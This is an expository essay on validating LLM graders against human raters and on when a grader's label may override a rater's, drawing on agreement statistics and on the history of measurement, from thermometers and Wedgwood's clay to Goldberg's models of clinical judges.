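# Validating LLM graders against human raters, and when a grader may override them

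## Graders, raters and what an override is

An LLM grader is a large language model that scores or labels text according to written instructions. Researchers and AI developers use graders to mark essays and exam scripts, decide whether a model has answered a benchmark question correctly, and flag bad behaviour in other models' output. Human raters used to do all of this work, so the usual way to check a grader is to have raters label a sample of the same items and count how often the labels match.

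*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on trivia questions. One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, excluding Lady Jane Grey, and the answer key lists Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Suppose a model answers "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". Under the study's guidelines, human raters should fail underspecified answers, so a careful rater would mark this one incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best graders, caught only 33.9% of the underspecified answers in the study, so it could easily mark this one correct. That verdict also has some merit, since only one Edward, one Mary and one Elizabeth reigned as Tudors. When a rater and a grader disagree like this, someone has to decide whose label to record.

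An override occurs when the grader's label stands although a rater has given a different one. People trusted the grader because it agreed with raters, so it is not obvious what would justify letting it correct them. The grader can also be stricter than the raters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the grader failed answers that raters had passed in 10.8% of cases and passed answers that raters had failed in 0.9%. Some of the answers it failed were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

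Machine grading is much older than language models. In 1966 the educational psychologist Ellis Page argued that computers could score essays, and two years later he published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. These programs counted surface features such as word count and fitted a formula to predict the scores human raters had given to a training set. Computing costs held the idea back until the 1990s. Educational Testing Service put its e-rater into commercial use in 1999, and testing organisations have needed rules for conflicts between human and machine scores ever since. LLMs removed the need for a training set because they could grade from instructions alone. Early results were mixed. The review in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that one team found ChatGPT better than crowdworkers but not trained annotators, while another researcher found its successor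 better than both. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023) gave the practice its current name and reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

### How a verdict and a gold label come about

A grader's prompt contains the item, a rubric (the criteria for judging it) and a list of permitted verdicts. It may also contain a reference answer. The prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. It contains a question, a reference answer (the "gold target") and a predicted answer, and the grader must choose one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Worked examples show how to grade awkward cases, and a wrong statement counts as incorrect even if the model hedged it. Other graders score a single answer without a reference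 answer, or compare two answers and name the better one.

Giving a grader a reference solution can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, judging each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 with one. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answer it was judging.

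To produce human labels, researchers write guidelines, have several raters label each item and then merge the labels into one, usually by majority vote. The study treats this merged label, called the gold label, as correct. Thakur and colleagues had three raters judge 1,200 answers and found that each agreed with the majority about 98.5% of the time, so they used only one rater per answer for the rest of the study. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, raters first labelled 299 items alone, then discussed the conflicts and settled their final labels before the researchers took the majority. Such discussion raises agreement among the raters, so the final agreement rate no longer measures how far they agree independently.

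A gold label is only as good as the raters who produced it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-examined 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task. It judged 45.3% of these annotations correct, a rate comparable to the LLMs'.

A reference is whatever a study scores the grader against, such as the gold label, a single rater, a group of experts or a fact established by other means. The choice of reference affects the result. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three graders agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with another on 90% to 95%. The annotators labelled different claims, which may explain part of the gap, but the first annotator also accepted borderline claims that GPT-5.2 rejected as overstated.

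If the rater and the grader follow different rules, as they may for the Tudor ordinals, their disagreement is weak evidence about either's competence. For this reason, *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) gave its raters the same field definitions as the grader. It also did not show them the grader's scores.

### Four powers a grader may have

The weakest power a grader can have is to advise, where the rater sees its verdict but makes the decision. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4 judgements that differed from their own, the raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but advice also pulls human labels towards the grader's, which makes them unreliable as a check on it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 had an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 0.47 against labels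 from unassisted annotators. Model scores were significantly higher against labels from annotators who had reviewed LLM suggestions. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement.

A grader can also have the power to send an item for a second look. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model answers, two LLM graders marked passages that native speakers might have missed, and each of these passages entered the dataset only if both human annotators agreed it was an error. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) sent all 163 items on which at least one of two graders disagreed with the benchmark's label to human adjudicators, who judged which of the conflicting labels was right. It also sent 20 undisputed items as controls.

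Substitution means using the grader in place of a rater because it does about as well as one. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label answers for training detectors of false statements, because labelling enough of them by hand was not feasible. No rater had labelled those answers, so the grader did not contradict any human label.

Real overrides are rarer, but *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus of car adverts labelled with the features they mention, contains one. The researchers compared 44 annotator identities with an LLM and, where they could, with other annotators. Their pre-registered rule flagged an identity only if it agreed poorly with both, and it flagged nobody because the data on peers were sparse. The researchers then removed two identities that met only the LLM condition and replaced their 30 records with the LLM's labels. A manual review of every record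 had first confirmed that both had misread the task. One entry, for example, linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. Agreement between humans and the LLM across the corpus rose from a kappa (a measure explained below) of 0.687 to 0.693. This is weak evidence of better labels, because removing the annotators who disagree most with a grader raises agreement with it whoever was right.

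Showing that a grader can substitute for a rater does not justify letting it override one. Suppose a rater and a grader each assign yes-or-no labels with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18 items in 100, and each will be right on nine of those. The grader is a good substitute, but always using its label when the two disagree would leave accuracy at 90%. An override rule helps only if the grader is right more often than the rater on the disputed items.

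In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) arranged the options for judging search results on a scale from human judgement through AI assistance and human verification to full automation. The scale has no separate place for an override, because a person makes the final decision under human verification and there is no human label to overrule under full automation. A related scale in the *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) ends with a category for LLMs that surpass human assessors, but only as a possibility to consider.

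### What the rating is about

Whether an override makes sense depends on what the rating is meant to measure. Some ratings record the rater's own reaction. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares such votes with GPT-4.1's verdicts and counts 1,102 cases in which GPT-4.1 picked the response that the user had voted against. Overriding those votes would record preferences the users did not have. At most, a grader might help spot a misclick. A developer who wants to know which response was more accurate may well trust GPT-4.1 over the user, but is then measuring a different construct (the quality a rating is meant to capture).

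The problem is harder for search engines, because assessors judge whether a document is relevant to somebody's need. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that an LLM has no information task of its own, so it cannot supply a gold standard. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) similarly recommends using graders to save assessors' time, not to replace them. But a hired assessor often has to imagine another searcher's need, and it is less clear that this guess deserves as much deference as a person's report of their own reaction.

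Other ratings are meant to capture the typical judgement of a group. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested LLMs on 20 sets of human ratings. One task is to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that a line belongs to a dialogue. If most people would give a line 1 and a particular rater gives it 3, a grader's 1 is the better estimate of what people think. Overriding that rater means claiming they are unrepresentative, which anyone can test by asking more people. But the grader cannot overrule the whole group, because the group's judgement is what it is meant to estimate.

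Page guessed in 1966 that a computer would one day agree with each human judge better than the other judges do. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports this result for two LLMs. Six people sorted web documents by subject, type, reasoning depth and education level, and each person agreed more with the LLMs than with the other people. A grader whose judgments fall near the middle of human opinion would produce that pattern.

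Some facts are true whatever raters say. For example, one question in Zheng and colleagues' test set is to find f(2) where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. If three raters fail the answer "0" and a grader passes it, the raters are wrong, and adding more raters who make the same mistake would not change that. In such cases an override can correct a unanimous panel, provided that somebody can check the fact without relying on the panel or the grader.

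The Tudor answer involves a fact, who reigned, and a convention, how much detail an answer needs. The rater and the grader disagree only about the convention. If the guidelines specify how much detail is needed, the rater is right, and an override would quietly change the rule. If the rubric leaves this open, both labels may be reasonable.

### Agreement, random error and shared bias

Four common measures come out of one table. These counts are imaginary, with the rater as the reference:

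| | Rater: correct | Rater: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Grader: incorrect | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items with matching labels, here 76 + 12 = 88%. That looks good until one notices that a "grader" which passed every answer unread would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

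The observed agreement pₒ is 0.88. The chance agreement pₑ is what two labellers would reach if they assigned labels at random while keeping their own totals. Here it is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704. Kappa is then 0.176 / 0.296, or about 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Such gaps between agreement and kappa are common. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 graders, 85% agreement on Zheng and colleagues' questions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Thakur and colleagues prefer the similar Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the two labellers' pooled totals. Unlike kappa, it does not reduce chance agreement when the grader is more generous than the rater. On the counts above, it also comes to 0.59.

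Sensitivity is the share of true positives that a labeller identifies, and specificity is the share of true negatives. If "correct" counts as positive and the rater's labels count as true, the grader has a sensitivity of 76/80, or 95%, and a specificity of 12/20, or 60%. It recognises most good answers but misses two in five bad ones. Neither agreement nor kappa shows this difference. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5-mini had the opposite tendency. Against human labels on 1,853 answers, it caught 869 of 873 incorrect ones but also failed 83 of 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The researchers had dropped 147 answers whose verdict flipped from false to factual on a re-check, so these rates exclude some hard cases.

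All of these figures are calculated as if the reference were correct. The table has 12 disagreements but doesn't show how many of them are the rater's mistakes.

Raters make two kinds of mistakes. The first, random error, varies from rater to rater or from day to day, as when one person misreads a line or another is tired. Averaging ratings or taking a majority vote reduces it. If raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. A grader can also remove much of this error, since boredom doesn't affect it, and in the group case above an override doesn't need to do more than that.

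Shared bias is error in the same direction by many raters, or by both the raters and the grader. Averaging does not remove it. If every rater gives long essays half a mark too much, the average of a thousand raters' marks for a long essay is still half a mark too high.

One-sided disagreement between a grader and human raters suggests a cause other than random error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the grader and the human majority disagreed on 24 of 299 items, and in all 24 the grader found inappropriate agreement with the user where the majority found none. The grader may have been too strict or the panel too forgiving, and the counts don't show which. For numerical marks, the equivalent precaution is to report the average signed error alongside the average size of the error, as *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) does for two computer-science exams, so that readers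 can see whether students lose or gain marks.

Comparing labels doesn't reveal a bias that the raters and the grader share, because the bias makes their labels match. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that their human and LLM judges may sometimes appear aligned only because similar biases affect both. A grader without the bias even scores lower for disagreeing with the raters. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) points out that a search engine loses marks when it ranks a document correctly but the human assessor judged that document wrongly. Faggioli and colleagues concluded that, with human labels as the gold standard, nobody could detect when LLMs became better judges than people.

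## Measurement theory on correcting the judgement that calibrated the instrument

Psychologists faced this problem long before LLM graders existed. People usually come to trust a new test of intelligence or anxiety because it agrees with someone's judgement, such as a teacher's or a psychiatrist's, but eventually the test and the judge disagree about a particular person. In the early 1950s, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl served on an American Psychological Association committee that had to specify what evidence a test needs before publication. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), they argued that the test can sometimes be trusted over the judge.

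### The bootstraps argument

The usual way to validate a test is to choose a criterion (the psychologists' word for a reference), measure the same people on both, and compute the correlation. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this method for replacing one test with another, as when a school replaces dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. Most researchers check graders the same way, and it works well for substitution. But it treats the criterion as an adequate definition of the thing measured. If nobody believes the criterion is adequate, checking it against a better criterion only raises the same question about the better one.

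Cronbach and Meehl's example of a doubtful criterion is a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". A psychologist uses the psychiatrist's ratings to find out whether people who count the dots in a certain test figure are rigid. One patient does not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that only habit makes one of these "the test" and the other "the criterion". The psychiatrist deserves priority only if someone has already shown that his methods measure the trait well. The same goes for a gold label, which is the reference because a study's designers chose it.

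A test can therefore start out less trusted than its criterion and end up more trusted. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way", and their example was the thermometer. People first got the notion of temperature from feeling that some things are hotter than others, and a column of mercury does not resemble that feeling. Four findings raised the thermometer's standing. The height of the column varied with felt heat. Different observers using mercury agreed well with one another. Physical relations were more regular when measured with the thermometer: samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with it. Physicists then worked out the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of unseen particles and accounts for the expansion of mercury. By then touch,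 the original criterion, had become marginal and very fallible evidence of temperature.

These findings are not equally strong evidence for the thermometer. Agreement with touch only makes it worth considering, and agreement between observers shows only that it has little random error. A count of the words in an essay could pass both tests, since it tends to rise with examiners' marks and everyone who counts carefully gets the same number, but nobody would let it overrule an examiner. The regular melting points are the first finding that could justify a correction, because they test touch and the thermometer against an expectation that came from neither. Two lumps of the same wax ought to melt at the same temperature. If they do so on the thermometer and not by touch, that is evidence for the thermometer that doesn't depend on already trusting it. The kinetic theory then gives a reason to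 expect good readings in conditions that nobody has checked.

Cronbach and Meehl's other example is closer to grading. Psychologists accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, they wrote, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three of his teachers complained that he was stupid, nobody would conclude that the test had failed. Unless someone found a mistake in the testing, psychologists would accept the score and look for what was holding back the child's work or distorting the teachers' view.

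That amounts to overriding a unanimous panel, and Cronbach and Meehl offer less support for it than for the thermometer. They name nothing comparable to the melting points or the kinetic theory. The teachers may also have been judging something else, such as how the child behaves in class. In that case the score and the teachers could both be right, so neither would have corrected the other.

In a passage that Cronbach and Meehl quote, the psychologist Anne Anastasi held that a test can be objectively validated only as a measure of a specified criterion, and that any claim beyond this "is pure speculation". On this view an override makes no sense, because whenever a test and its criterion differ, the test is wrong by definition. Faggioli and colleagues met the same problem when they considered human labels as the gold standard for search results.

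Cronbach and Meehl answered that evidence can come from a pattern of results in which no single measure is the standard. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed an exam. This result alone doesn't show whether the test measures anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful shocks impair thinking and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains these results together much better than ambition does, although each measure is flawed. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that Anastasi had allowed this kind of interpretation elsewhere in the same article.

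Their answer refutes the claim that everything beyond the criterion is speculation. But Anastasi still has a point, because someone who has compared a test only with its criterion has no pattern to appeal to. A study that reports only how often a grader agrees with its raters has the same problem.

### Testing a thermometer without a thermometer

Cronbach and Meehl covered the history of the thermometer in a paragraph. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang wrote a book about it, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and a set of NYU lecture slides with the same title summarises and quotes the book. Chang begins with a circularity. To read temperature from the height of a liquid, one has to know how the height changes with temperature. Finding that out means measuring both, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

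This became a practical problem when thermometers used different liquids. Thermometers marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water had to agree at those two points, but they disagreed in between. The NYU slides reproduce a comparison in which an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26 when a mercury thermometer read 50. Nobody had an independent measure of the true temperature to decide which was right.

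Chang's solution starts from touch, which provides no numbers but is good enough to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. No one would have trusted an instrument that reversed this order. Under his principle of respect, a new standard must agree sufficiently with the old one, but the old one does not have unconditional authority. Chang uses "sufficiently" to express an intention to keep the older standard as far as that is plausible. He sets no figure for it, so a researcher cannot use the principle to decide whether 80% agreement is enough.

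In the classic case for trusting an instrument over touch, a person puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, which feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, which shows differences in heat but has no numbered scale, gives the same reading throughout the lukewarm water. We can side with the thermoscope here without assuming that it is right in general, because the same water cannot have two temperatures at once, so touch must be wrong for at least one hand. Similarly, if a rater passes an answer on Monday and fails the same answer on Thursday, one of the two labels must be wrong, whatever the correct label is.

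An error that everyone makes is harder to notice. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, mentions in passing that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel. A poll of visitors would repeat the mistake, whereas a thermoscope corrects it. The three-bowl experiment helps make that correction credible by showing that what a hand feels depends on what it felt before. A visitor who comes in from the summer heat should therefore find the cave cool, even though it is warmer than in winter. This explanation predicts where people will go wrong, and the evidence for it is independent of the dispute about caves.

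Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and may then correct it. *Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang, 2015) describes the later stages. By the late eighteenth century, scientists commonly trusted mercury thermometers, without full justification, and used them to collect a great deal of data. Those data and some new theory persuaded them that gas thermometers were more accurate, so they made these the standard and used them to correct mercury thermometers. Research on gases led to thermodynamics, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used around 1850 to define an absolute temperature that does not depend on the properties of any one substance. Gas thermometers were only approximately right by that standard.

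Part of the case against mercury thermometers required no reference standard. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, because he assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time. According to the figures on the NYU slides, when an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 °C and one made of crystal read 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C.

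Regnault's test can rule out an instrument but cannot prove one correct, since two types of instrument might each be self-consistent and still disagree. A thermometer containing another gas read almost three degrees lower than the air thermometer at around 320 °C. Applying the test to graders means having the same answer scored more than once, and it uses no human labels.

The corrections also shrank as the work went on. Joule and Thomson calculated that where the absolute scale, counted from the freezing point of water, stood at 300, an air thermometer would be about 0.4 of a degree low. A later method, which the NYU slides credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, made the correction repeatable. It writes the law for a real gas as

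pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the gas's departure from ideal behaviour. One estimates φ by treating the air thermometer's readings as if they were absolute temperatures, uses it to recalibrate the thermometer, and then does the same again with the better readings. That looks circular. It is legitimate because φ is tiny, about 0.1% at the melting point of ice and standard pressure, so a small error in the readings causes a far smaller error in the correction. Had the first readings been badly wrong, or had each correction been as large as the last, the procedure would have had no claim to be getting anywhere.

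### Mutual grounding and Wedgwood's clay

Mercury thermometers don't work in a kiln, because the mercury boils and the glass softens. Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century porcelain maker, instead measured the heat of his kilns by how much clay shrank, since clay shrinks more the hotter it gets. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes how he moulded each piece of clay to fit the widest gap of a brass gauge. After firing, the piece fitted a narrower part of the gauge, and its position gave the reading. Wedgwood found this more accurate than judging heat by eye from shades of colour.

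Wedgwood's scale was also badly wrong. His conversion to ordinary degrees put the melting point of gold at 2,892 °C, and the modern figure is 1,064 °C. Comparing more pieces of clay with each other would not have revealed that the whole scale was stretched. Potters could not have revealed it either, because they could tell which of two kilns was hotter, but not by how many degrees.

Serious doubts arose only after Wedgwood's death in 1795, according to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*. The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau had by then presented an instrument that measured the expansion of a platinum rod. Barwich and Chang list other methods, which measured how long a hot object took to cool, how much ice it melted or how much it warmed a quantity of cold water. Scientists eventually kept the methods that agreed reasonably well with each other and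 gave up Wedgwood's, which disagreed with them.

Barwich and Chang call this mutual grounding. Researchers start with several somewhat plausible standards, find a group that roughly agree, and treat that agreement as provisional support for each one. Something similar happened at the cold end of the temperature scale. According to the NYU slides, the French physicist Claude Pouillet compared the expansion of air, the current in a junction of two metals and the expansion of alcohol in 1837, and found them roughly proportional to one another. He measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C with the metal junction, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

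Barwich and Chang think that rejecting Wedgwood's method was neither absolutely right nor absolutely wrong, and that the aim was a set of standards stable enough for further work. Mutual grounding deserves more credit than a majority vote among instruments, where the majority can share an error. Melting ice, cooling metal and expanding platinum depend on different physical processes, so one flaw is unlikely to have pushed them all in the same direction.

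### Whether human judgements can follow the same path

Temperature is a physical quantity, and its history may not carry over to qualities that only people can report. Eran Tal raised this doubt in a 2013 survey of the philosophy of measurement, which Barwich and Chang quote. His example was questionnaires about well-being and quality of life. He doubted that the iterative process that had stabilised physical quantities could settle whether these questionnaires measure what they should, or whether to define well-being as whatever the best-correlated ones measure.

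Barwich and Chang replied with tests of smell, which matter to doctors because a declining sense of smell can be an early sign of Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. One leading kit, from the University of Pennsylvania, has forty scratch-and-sniff items and yields a single score. Another, Sniffin' Sticks, uses felt pens and separately measures whether people can detect a faint odour, tell odours apart and name them. The choice of kit affects what a study finds. Patients who had lost part of the brain to surgery were worse at naming odours but no worse at detecting them, so a single score risks mixing abilities that can fail separately. What looked like inaccuracy in one of the kits could therefore be a difference in what they measure, whereas mercury and alcohol thermometers both measure temperature.

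Another test records a person's sniff, which changes when people are exposed to certain odours, such as foul ones. If someone reports no smell but their sniff changes, the nose has probably detected the odour and the problem is somewhere other than the nose. This gives researchers evidence against a person's report that doesn't depend on anyone's report.

The reply shows that measurements based on human judgement can improve by iteration, which answers part of Tal's doubt. But smell has receptors that biologists can study and a sniff that a machine can record. Well-being has no agreed equivalent, and it is hard to name one for the helpfulness of an answer. Factual correctness is easier to check, because someone can often look up the fact. Barwich and Chang meet the same difficulty with intelligence. They see nothing wrong with combining tests whose results correlate, but they call it "highly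 problematic" to treat the resulting factor as the measure of intelligence. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the Binet example.

### A model built from the judge

The comparison with thermometers has another weakness. Mercury expands with heat regardless of what people feel, so its early agreement with touch was a discovery about the world. An LLM learns from text that people wrote, and developers often train it further on people's ratings, so it may agree with raters simply because it learned their judgements, errors included. One might conclude that it can only repeat what people already think.

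Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested an extreme version of this worry by building models only from a judge's own judgements and asking whether they could outperform the judge. He used the records of 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists who saw only these scores had rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

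Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings. This gave 11 weights, one per score, which together predicted how that psychologist would rate a patient. The fitting made no use of the diagnoses. Only afterwards did he compare the psychologists and their models with the diagnoses, and he found these correlations:

| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
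| Simple formula using five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The model outperformed the psychologist whose judgements it was fitted to in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons, so the advantage was not an effect of fitting and testing on the same patients.

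An equation shows where the advantage comes from. A judge's accuracy has two parts:

r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ shows how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well the judge's model predicts the judge. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high when the judge weights the scores correctly. C measures any valid insight that a linear formula misses. The model keeps the judge's weights, applies them without fail and drops everything else, which leaves

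r(model) = G·Rₑ

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Removing the inconsistency adds 0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07, and losing the extra insight subtracts about 0.05, so the net gain is close to the 0.03 in the table. Goldberg attributed the inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which are sources of random error.

Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists had already removed most of that error, so a model of the average had little left to remove and was slightly less accurate than the average itself. In this study, a model built entirely from human judgements could usually correct the person it was built from, but not the whole group.

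The equation also shows that such a model keeps any errors in the judges' weights. Even for the average of the 29 psychologists, G was only 0.72. Individual quirks largely cancel out across so many people, so most of the shortfall from 1 probably came from weights that the psychologists got wrong together. The shortfall accounts for the whole gap between the best linear formula, at 0.46, and the model of the average, at 0.33, since 0.72 × 0.46 is 0.33.

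More ratings from the same psychologists would not have closed that gap. If examiners all mark essays as 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times length, with some noise, a regression on their marks will recover both weights and leave out the noise. But if length should count for nothing, adding a thousand more marked essays will only estimate the mistaken 0.4 more precisely. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and his colleague Goldine Gleser, who warned that when judges share misconceptions about the information in front of them, a model of those judges will also weight it badly.

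Goldberg could show that the models were better only because he had the diagnoses, which also came from clinicians. If he had had only the psychologists' ratings, every disagreement between a model and its psychologist would have looked like the model's mistake. He also couldn't have found the best model by checking which psychologist agreed most with the others. Models of psychologists close to the group average performed about as well as the average, while models of less typical psychologists did either much better or much worse. If graders behave like these models, high agreement with a panel is a good way to rule out terrible graders, but it is poor evidence that a grader is better than the panel.

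Later work suggests that the models' success owed less to captured expertise than it appeared. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that linear formulas beat clinical intuition even when their weights are far from optimal, including formulas that weight every score equally. Much of their advantage seems to come from consistency.

Unlike Goldberg's models, an LLM grader has not learned from one panel's ratings alone, which could help it. Its training text includes textbooks and reference works, so it may have learned facts that the raters in a given study don't know. Researchers can also supply information in the prompt, such as the reference solutions in Zheng and colleagues' maths test. So a grader may or may not share a particular error with a particular panel, even though it learned from people. Researchers have to check this by some means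 other than comparing the grader's labels with the panel's.

### Why agreement needs independent methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that validating a test, or showing that it measures the right thing, requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two very similar methods, they argued, shows only that a measurement is reliable, since both methods can share the same distortion.

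They also asked researchers to measure more than one quality with each method. Suppose a grader and a rater both score essays for accuracy and clarity, and their accuracy scores correlate at 0.70. If the grader's accuracy scores also correlate at 0.68 with the rater's clarity scores, the grader and rater are probably both responding to something more general, such as fluent prose. The 0.70 is then weak evidence that the grader measures accuracy. An ordinary agreement study would not detect this problem because it compares labels for only one quality.

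Isaac uses an example from physics to show what independent methods can establish. In the early twentieth century, several physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin derived it from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan reached a similar value by measuring the electric charge on oil drops, where the same jiggling interfered with the measurement. Other physicists got similar values from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky.

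Isaac takes this match as evidence of an objective feature of the world. Chang is more cautious. On the NYU slides he holds that truth is not a usable criterion of progress, and he judges standards by virtues such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Isaac adds a qualification that matters more for graders than this dispute. The measurements did not similarly confirm that matter consists of particles, because every method assumed it, and agreement among methods cannot test an assumption they all make.

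By this reasoning, three LLMs trained on much the same text add less support to one another than their number suggests, and so do three raters who share a background and a set of guidelines. Running a program to see whether it works, or looking up a date in an archive, is a more independent check on either group. Independence also depends on the error at issue. A grader doesn't get tired at the end of the day, so it is a good check on a rater's fatigue. It may still be a poor check on the rater's liking for long answers. (Statisticians often assume something stricter, conditional independence, under which one labeller's errors tell nothing about another's once the true label is fixed.)

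### Conditions for an override

The requirements for an override depend on the error it is meant to correct. Goldberg's results suggest that consistently imitating ordinary human judgement may be enough to correct one person's slips. Correcting a mistake that a whole panel makes requires information from outside the panel.

Any override would have to meet these conditions:

- The grader and the rater judge the same quality by the same rules, and it is a quality about which the rater can be mistaken.
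- The grader agrees with raters where their judgement is most secure, as thermometers agreed with touch about ice and boiling water.
- It gives the same label to the same item when nothing relevant has changed, and it is still the same grader when people come to rely on it.
- On the items in dispute, it is right more often than the rater it would overrule.

An override of a panel whose members agree would have to meet four more:

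- The grader's labels fit facts that neither the grader nor the panel supplied better than the panel's labels do, as mercury readings fitted the melting points.
- Those facts come from methods that do not share the suspected error with the grader.
- Someone can explain why people go wrong on items of this kind, and the explanation also holds in cases outside the dispute.
- Later evidence can still demote the grader, as it demoted mercury and Wedgwood's clay.

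## Studies of agreement between graders and human raters

The usual evidence that a grader is valid is a study of its agreement with human raters. Such a study can show whether the grader matches the raters where their judgement is reliable, but it is weak evidence about which is right when the grader and the raters disagree.

### How the standard study works

Researchers first draw a sample of the items that the grader will have to label. Two or more raters label every item independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researchers measure how often the raters agree with each other and how often the grader agrees with the raters. If the two rates are about equal, they usually conclude that the grader can stand in for a rater.

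A grader's agreement with a human rater should be judged against how often human raters agree with each other. Agreement on 80% of items is poor for arithmetic, where careful people would nearly always agree, but good for a task on which two careful people would agree only 75% of the time.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, followed this design closely. They were testing ways to detect hallucinations (false statements by a language model), so they needed to know which of many thousands of answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers by comparing each with a reference answer. Two people then labelled 400 of them without access to its verdicts:

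| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two raters | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Grader and first rater | 98.8% | 0.97 |
| Grader and second rater | 96.2% | 0.93 |

Chauhan and colleagues concluded that their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, added no more noise than human raters do. GPT-4o wrote half of the 400 answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the other half. The grader agreed with human raters equally well on both halves (a kappa of 0.95), so they found no evidence that it favoured its own answers.

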